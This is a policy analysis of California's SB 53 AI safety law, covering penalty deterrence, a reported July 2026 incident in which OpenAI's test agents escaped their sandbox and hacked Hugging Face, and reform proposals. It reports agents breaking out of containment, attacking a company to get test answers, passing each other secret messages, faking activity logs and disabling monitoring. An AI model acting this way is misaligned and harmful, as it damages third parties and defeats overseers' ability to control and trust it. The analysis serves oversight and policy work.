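For some duties, the fine is large enough to make complying the less expensive choice. If a quarterly summary takes $20,000 of staff time, a developer that doesn't send it saves $20,000 but faces an expected cost of $100,000. Skipping safety work can be worth far more. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue leaves out ten tests it had promised and so releases a model two weeks early, which raises its revenue by 1 percent during those two weeks. It would gain about $7.7 million, so a single $1 million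 fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, by contrast, called a $1 million penalty under SB 53 excessive for a possible paperwork error, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them.

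The first objection is weak, because the act ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and a judge need not impose the maximum for a late form. The proposed grace period would have seriously weakened deterrence, because a company that can avoid the penalty by correcting a breach after the state notices it has little financial reason to comply before then. A grace period also makes little sense when a developer skipped a test before release, since the public has already faced the risk.

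The size of the penalty depends largely on how courts count violations, which the act doesn't explain. The table uses the same developer, with a gain of $7.7 million and a one in ten chance of having to pay. Its last row applies the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover for a company this size.

| How the fine is set | Maximum fine | Expected cost | Chance of paying at which the breach stops being profitable |
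|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| One for each of ten skipped tests | $10 million | $1 million | 77 percent |
| One for each of 100 days | $100 million | $10 million | 7.7 percent |
| 3 percent of yearly turnover | $600 million | $60 million | 1.3 percent |

California could reasonably argue for one violation per test, since each test was a separate promise. Counting each day as a violation would be harder to defend, because legislators could have written daily penalties into the act and did not. Daily fines also deter only if they are large enough. New York and Illinois can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, but a full year of those fines is $365,000, less than ten minutes' revenue for the same developer. New York also bans operating a frontier model without a current statement, which is a much stronger threat.

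Court orders can be a similarly strong deterrent. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop an unlawful practice. A two-week suspension of a model that brought in half of the developer's revenue would cost the developer about $380 million, so a 3 percent chance of such an order would outweigh the $7.7 million gain. But a judge would probably be reluctant to shut down a popular product over skipped tests, and might only order the developer to run them. The developer would then keep what it had earned from the early release.

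A developer publicly found to have broken its safety promises could also lose customers and staff. Evidence from other kinds of misconduct is mixed. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues found in 2008 that American companies that had misstated their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. In an earlier study of environmental violations, Karpoff and other colleagues found almost no loss beyond the legal costs. A likely reason is that false accounts hurt investors, who can sell their shares, while pollution mostly hurts people who do no business with the company. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe also do no business with the developer, although a company that relies on its model would have its own reasons to worry about safety.

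Even with the larger estimate, a single fine would not be enough to deter the developer. A $1 million penalty and $7.5 million of lost reputation, with a one in ten chance of both, give an expected cost of $850,000. If the court counted ten violations and the damage to reputation grew in proportion, the expected cost would be $8.5 million, slightly more than the developer gained. It would be less than the gain if the chance of being penalised fell from one in ten to one in twenty. In this calculation, hiring enough investigators to double that chance is worth as much as doubling the fine, and California could fund them in the next budget without amending SB 53.

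## What the laws did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computer system and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. SB 53 had been in force for just over six months, and this was its first serious test. State officials said the attack did not meet the act's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. When California sued OpenAI in November, it brought two claims under much older laws.

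OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed system, but they reached the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

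Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. There are no reports of injuries. The dates below for the attack and OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
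| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services tells legislators that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| Late August | Two outside research groups publish a report on the attack |
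| September | California subpoenas OpenAI |
| 12 November | Advocacy groups sue five AI companies |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| Early December | No ruling in California's case has come to light |

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company with duties under SB 53. In January it was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The duty to report also covers unreleased models, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on whether it was a critical safety incident. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets different conditions for each of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

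The clauses on model weights and on loss of control both apply only if there is death or bodily injury. OpenAI evidently lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured, so the loss-of-control clause did not apply, and hacking more companies would not have changed that.

Property damage alone can count as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and the act covers intangible property, which might include stolen data. The agents' conduct fits the definition of a catastrophic risk well, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the risk came to pass as soon as the agents escaped their developer's control, and that any harm afterwards was enough. The act tells courts to construe it liberally, which would help that argument.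 Still, the definition includes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a court would probably expect harm on that scale.

The clause on models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring is the difficult one, because it does not require any harm. METR, one of the two outside groups that studied the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems a very clear way to deceive the people who monitor a model.

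The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer. This is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local's description of the act as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. It could argue that testing advanced hacking means encouraging a model to get past any controls it encounters, but it had not asked the agents to falsify their logs or leave the system.

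The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The act gives no baseline for measuring an increase. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and that breaking into one company does not prove a model could do a billion dollars of damage. But hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company without instructions, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The argument that the condition was met seems somewhat stronger, since the clause requires only increased risk, not actual harm. There is at least a reasonable case that OpenAI owed the state a report.

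California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local covered the hearing but didn't report which condition he thought was missing. The research report with METR's findings came out about two weeks later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In a later statement, the office wrote that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the statement doesn't address whether this attack was reportable under the deception clause.

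If the clause did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. If OpenAI learned of the deception only from the researchers' report, it had until about mid-September.

No incident report under SB 53 has become public, but OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities but did not say which ones. The anonymized summary due in January may not show whether OpenAI filed a report.

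Another weakness of the 15-day clock is that it starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. A developer that monitors its models badly will discover incidents late, or never, so its deadline will be delayed or never set.

New York and Illinois copied the four-part definition, so the same attack in 2027 would raise the same doubts there. Their 72-hour deadline would be an improvement only for incidents that a developer has to report.

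The definition was once broader. In 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, Senator Scott Wiener's office described reportable incidents as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without mentioning injury. A California State Assembly committee analysis likewise described a mechanism for tracking "severe or high-risk events". Most people would say the Hugging Face attack fits either description.

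### How the facts came out

Almost everything the public knows about the attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, journalists, or METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so their report could not establish what OpenAI knew in May. According to Mission Local, the nonprofits also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. SB 53 gave no official the power to widen the investigation.

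Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also got into other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. KQED had pointed out in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often models had escaped at companies that did not disclose it.

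A later disclosure may fit the deception clause better than the attack does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for evaluations. It would still matter whether the agents had deceived anyone and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

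Even the legislators who oversee the act could not tell how it was working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation by early September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena that month, according to the Los Angeles Times, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives October. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

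The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

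The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company failed to follow its internal policies and went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim direct knowledge. No court had ruled on them when the suit was filed.

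The complaint relies heavily on other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information. IBTimes UK reports that in one incident, in June, the agents allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. In another, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

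The state adds that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes it sound as if there had been 80 attacks. IBTimes UK more carefully describes them as cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the number is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of losing control. Still, it is the best evidence so far of how much SB 53's definition can miss. OpenAI had no duty to report a case unless it involved an injury, catastrophic damage or the kind of deception the law covers. The number became public through the attorney general's lawsuit.

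Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. He alleges that the company has supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders in response to his subpoenas, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that other labs have identified the problem, but that does not excuse misleading statements about it. His reply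 did not address what OpenAI had withheld. The lawsuit may reveal this, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other and ask the judge to compel it.

The case will also take up a good part of the state's capacity. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and the department received eight positions in total for SB 53, though the list doesn't show how much time each lawyer spends on the case.

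### Why the state may have preferred older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. SB 53 does not appear in the caption or the introduction, and press accounts of the two claims do not mention it. The state may still rely on SB 53 later in the complaint, which is 31 pages long according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). It could do so through its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute.

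If any of the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke was part of its frontier AI framework, breaking it also violated SB 53. OpenAI's assurances about monitoring might fall under the act's ban on misleading statements. SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, so Bonta could have sued under both.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Penalties only for large frontier developers | Any business | Anyone |
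| What the state must prove | A missing document or report, a broken framework, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Unreasonable interference with a community or a considerable number of people |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | None |
| Court order to change conduct | Not in the act | Yes | Yes |
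| Giving up profits or returning money | Not in the act | California seeks both | Not the usual remedy |

The older Unfair Competition Law is easier to use against misleading statements than SB 53. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith, while under the older law the state generally needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. OpenAI could also argue that SB 53's ban does not cover a claim about the security of a test environment, because the claim concerned neither catastrophic risk nor OpenAI's framework. The state can avoid that dispute by using the older law.

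The smaller penalty can still add up to more. At $2,500 each, 400 violations equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack against both, the total would be at least $85 million. Courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law.

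The order that Bonta wants is probably a more important part of the case than the money. It would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 requires neither, so a judge could set a safety standard that the legislature chose not to write.

The public nuisance claim is less conventional. This area of law developed to deal with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells, but Californian courts have since held paint manufacturers responsible under it for lead paint in old houses, in a case that settled for $305 million in 2019. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could answer that a company has to test whether its models can hack to learn how dangerous they are.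 That is a better defense of the decision to run the tests than of how OpenAI ran them.

### What states without a frontier AI law did

Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to the company that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve 11 categories of documents, including records of earlier intrusions and of any concerns about its testing, and to make sure nobody punished whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop similar hacking tests until it could show it ran them safely, a pause that no California official can order under SB 53.

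None of these 15 states has a frontier AI safety law. In Utah, one of the 15, HB 286 died in February after the White House objected to it. All 15 attorneys general are Republicans, so the administration's opposition to state AI laws has not stopped state officials in its own party from using general laws against a developer.

On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California issued its own subpoena later, going by the Los Angeles Times' dates. Marshall may find it harder to win a case, because he would have to connect an attack on another AI company with deception of consumers in Alabama.

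Florida's lawsuit is a weaker comparison because the complaint was public by the beginning of June, so it cannot have been a response to the attack. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI under Florida's unfair practices act and common law. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states have sued OpenAI over the harm its chatbot allegedly does to children and other users. These suits still show that states could sue a frontier developer without a special statute.

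On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups could not have sued under SB 53's safety provisions.

### What SB 53 added

In July, Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought his law was strong but that more work remained. He gave an unfavourable view of it in September, when he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

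Read favourably, SB 53 was meant to give government evidence on which to base later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve colleagues, describes the act this way and calls it "a critical first step". The writers have some stake in the approach, since one of them helped to lead the expert group whose principles SB 53 follows. They also accept that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

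Later events give this reading some support. The act had made one office responsible for incident reports, so legislators could question that office 20 days after OpenAI's announcement and learn that it did not consider the attack reportable. Alabama had no such office. By 25 August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

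The act could also be helping in ways the public can't see. For example, its whistleblower section might have protected a safety engineer who noticed the warning signs in May and went to the attorney general. Bonta's office is still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward. If the office brings a claim under SB 53, it can compare OpenAI's conduct with the written promises in the company's published framework.

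More evidence supports the unfavourable reading. No important public fact about the attack is known to have come out because SB 53 required it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI chose which researchers to admit, and Bonta obtained the figure of 80 through an investigation he could have opened without the act. His two claims rest on laws that would exist without SB 53. States without a frontier law demanded documents just as quickly.

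Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is plausible. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents to the attorney general, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on it. Neither required an injury, but the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same argument as under SB 53's deception clause. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Whether the bill would have prevented the attack is less clear. Its yearly audits were due to begin in 2026, but an auditor might not have looked at the test environment in time.

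On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws (Wiener, Alex Bores and, in Illinois, Daniel Didech) responded to the attack by calling on the leading developers to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that the pact would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

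SB 53 requires OpenAI to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use of its models, which arguably includes testing them. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them described weaknesses in the test environment before the attack. If one from the spring of 2026 did, the act gave the state a warning, and officials apparently did not act on it in time. If none did, the duty most relevant to this incident produced nothing useful.

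## Which further rules each theory of change needs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Governor Newsom and Senator Wiener all said there was more to do on AI safety rules. Which new rules matter most depends on how one expects the laws to reduce harm.

| Theory of change | Rules it cannot do without | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | A minimum standard for frameworks; duties before internal use; a wider incident definition | Developers can keep weak promises, and officials don't hear about danger inside a company |
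| Norm-setting | A minimum standard specific enough for outsiders to compare companies | Companies mean different things by the same words, so no common practice forms |
| Groundwork | A wider incident definition; an office that can write and update rules; eventually, a power to halt training or release | Legislators have no record to work from, and no official can act on a warning |

All three theories also need the thresholds to keep covering the most dangerous models. The direct-effect theory needs auditors to check compliance as well.

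### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The company wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

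*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. Developers would look for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its private data. The word "could" seems to cover failed attempts, and the definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, but other known incidents might not. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed in July that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That incident probably exposed nobody's confidential information. The agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI may not have affected a third party.

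Going by press accounts, OpenAI did not ask for a minimum standard for frameworks, larger penalties or a power for officials to stop a model. Part of its request overlaps with SB 53, which, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes, already requires large developers to address the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. OpenAI's amendment would add an explicit duty to monitor the model.

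That duty would be expensive. OpenAI said its security improvements had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. If the duty applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, few small developers would have to pay for it, so his objection is mainly a reason to be careful about lowering that threshold.

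OpenAI had itself worried about small companies in 2025. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the environmental law that made housing much harder to build in California. It seems fair to call OpenAI's 2026 request a "reversal", because Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI prefers to call it a change of emphasis because the letter did not name the act.

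Senator Scott Wiener does not appear to have answered the request directly. That September he proposed a pact under which developers would pace their work on more powerful models "until safety research catches up", according to his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The pact would be voluntary, so it would not fill any of the gaps in SB 53.

The legislature did not amend SB 53 before its session ended on 31 August. A California bill must be public in its final form for 72 hours before a vote, so legislators had only about a week to draft and negotiate a change. They passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover independent assessments and auditors. OpenAI supported bills on both subjects in September, along with bills on companion chatbots and biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills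 while calling for national regulation*.

### Newsom's order and the recommendations that followed

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the changes it had to consider:

- making developers host independent evaluators in their labs;
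- making independent bodies verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent body would keep testing;
- counting loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack, as a critical safety incident.

Newsom's executive order gave officials until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch was feasible, but did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom had vetoed some of the same ideas in SB 1047. He had also suggested a special legislative session, which could have considered the recommendations before the new year.

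The order's expert group had little time. Newsom announced its members less than eight weeks before the deadline, on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). His previous group had taken about nine months.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, nevertheless went further than the order. Its main proposals, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline safety standards and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report critical incidents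 within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

All of this needs legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly after taking office in January. In a statement quoted by CalMatters, he committed to "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That phrase omits baseline standards, which the direct-effect theory probably needs most. Tino Cuéllar of Anthropic, who had helped to lead Newsom's earlier expert group, told CalMatters he was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation, but that comment does not endorse the shutdown power.

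### A minimum standard for frameworks

SB 53 requires developers to keep their safety commitments but lets them commit to very little. Legislators could close this gap with a general duty like the one in the original RAISE bill, which ARI prefers. That bill required reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity and safeguards. Courts would decide what was reasonable, probably years after a model's release, so companies would have to guess until then.

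The alternative is for officials to write more specific standards. ARI suggests starting with the best practices in companies' own commitments. Newsom's proposals moved in this direction during the autumn. His order referred to standards "deemed adequate by an independent verification organization", which would have let a private body decide which standards were adequate. Under the November proposals, the state would set the standards and licensed private bodies would turn them into tests, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This is better because a developer could otherwise choose the body with the lowest standards.

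It is hard to know how demanding the standard should be. The best of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored earned only about a third of the marks. If California required close to full marks, every company would be in breach as soon as the standard took effect, but requiring only what all of them already do would change nothing. A standard that rose over several years would at least give companies time to build better safeguards.

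Accounts also differ on whom the proposal would bind. The Governor of California announced standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The wider version would cover startups that SB 53 mostly does not regulate and make Kimura's warning about a moat much more persuasive. Trade associations that already call audits subjective would probably object to either version.

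The norms theory needs less from a standard. Officials could make every developer answer the same questions, such as how many hours outside testers spent attacking a model, in the same order, even if they set no required level of safety. Customers and journalists could then compare the answers. This would cost companies little and make a weak commitment harder to hide in a long document.

### Incidents that injure nobody

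A wider definition of an incident has the broadest support of any proposal here. The September order asked for it, Becerra has promised it, and OpenAI wants developers to monitor for incidents that meet a version of it. To reliably cover events like the Hugging Face attack, legislators would have to remove the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. They would also have to state that an escape during a test counts, unless the developer had set out to make the model escape and the model stayed within the test's limits.

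Near misses are harder to define, and there may be many of them. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If five developers each reported 80 cases a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports. Each of its two SB 53 staff would have to handle nearly one every working day. They could read that many short reports but not investigate them.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets different reporting deadlines for different types of incident. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for some other harms, according to CSIS. California could likewise keep its proposed 48-hour limit for escapes that reach another organisation's systems and ask for a quarterly list of all other escapes.

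Confidential reports would be enough for the direct-effect theory, because officials could use them to warn other developers. They would do little for norms, because customers and investors can't react to incidents they never hear about. KQED contrasts AI developers with hacked companies, which California requires to disclose data breaches. A developer could report in confidence first, then publish a summary after fixing the flaw.

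### Duties before a company uses its own model

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases a model, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal testing. The summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires may reach the state months after staff start using a model. OpenAI's proposed monitoring would help, and the November report goes further and calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

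The difficulty is deciding when the duty begins. Developers save and test many intermediate versions of a model during training, which would take far longer if each version needed an outside assessment first. A more practical trigger would be the first time a developer lets a model run code, reach a network or work for staff outside the team that trains it. The developer would have to test the model's containment before then and keep a dated record.

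This duty could have prevented more of the harm in July than any change to incident reporting, since an outside tester might have found the flaw that let the agents reach the internet. But a two-week check before each important internal use would delay research at a careful company, and a rival that skipped the check would gain two weeks. That is a reason to make the duty binding on all large developers, though the delay is also why they are likely to resist it.

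### Who keeps the rules up to date

New York's office can already write rules, but California's cannot. SB 53 as it stood in July 2025 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). CSIS quotes a version that barred him from adding less wealthy developers without a new law, even if he found that they created substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators then removed the power altogether.

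Officials who can expand the rules without a vote may expand them too far, and companies would have to follow a changing regulation as well as the statute. Legislators could limit this power by letting an office change the thresholds and technical requirements but not create new kinds of duty. A proposed ballot measure would go further and create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

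The computing threshold shows why speed matters. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, performance that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take a tenth as many by the end of 2027. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Those estimates leave out models whose developers reveal too little, so the real numbers are probably higher. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many more models. The $500 million revenue test would still spare small companies the heavier duties, including any small company with a dangerous model.

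Without rulemaking, California must rely on its yearly reports, which start on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology will report on SB 53's definitions, and must consider similar federal and international thresholds and whether a company could tell, before training a model, whether the law would cover it. Legislators could put a clear recommendation, such as a new computing threshold, directly into a bill.

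The incident report from Cal OES could be useful even if it is almost empty. If it listed no critical safety incidents for a year in which one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, legislators would have official evidence of how much the definition of such incidents misses. The attorney general's report on whistleblowers could show whether contractors are trying to report problems and finding that they aren't protected. A fourth document due by the same date, listed in the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, is a framework for the public computing cluster CalCompute. If the state funds the cluster, it could eventually give outside researchers the computing power to test safeguards.

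Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, but with a two-thirds vote in each house it could take effect immediately. SB 53's final text received more than two thirds in both houses, although a stronger bill would probably lose some of those votes.

### Power to stop a model

Under the November proposals, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. UA.News reports that the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift it when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain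 a model itself, and that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut one down.

The shutdown power would be useful only if officials learned of the danger in time, and without wider reporting requirements they would mostly learn of emergencies from the news. OpenAI's agents finished their attack on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own test a week later. A shutdown order at that point could have stopped further tests but not the attack. To prevent the attack, officials would have needed to hear about the irregular activity in May, which OpenAI probably had no duty to report.

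A mistaken suspension order could be very expensive. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earned half of it from one model, each day of suspension would cost it about $27 million in revenue, not counting losses to hospitals and businesses that relied on the model. An order also cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. Wiener told Mission Local that countless open-source models are already free to download and alter.

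The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would work much better as federal law, because a company can move research to another state more easily than it can give up customers in California. CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials something to measure.

Opposition to a shutdown power is likely to be strong. CSIS calls the kill switch one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, and found no kill switch in the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local after the attack that he did not regret opposing SB 1047. He would rather have a federal AI Safety Institute regulate reinforcement learning, a training method he blames for the attack.

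### What the European Union can already do

The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission several of these powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself or hire independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

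The EU's underlying duties are also stronger than California's. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks (roughly, those large enough to affect the whole EU), whether or not they have promised to. The heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as subject to them. The Code of Practice contains the details, and a company that doesn't sign it must show that it complies in another way.

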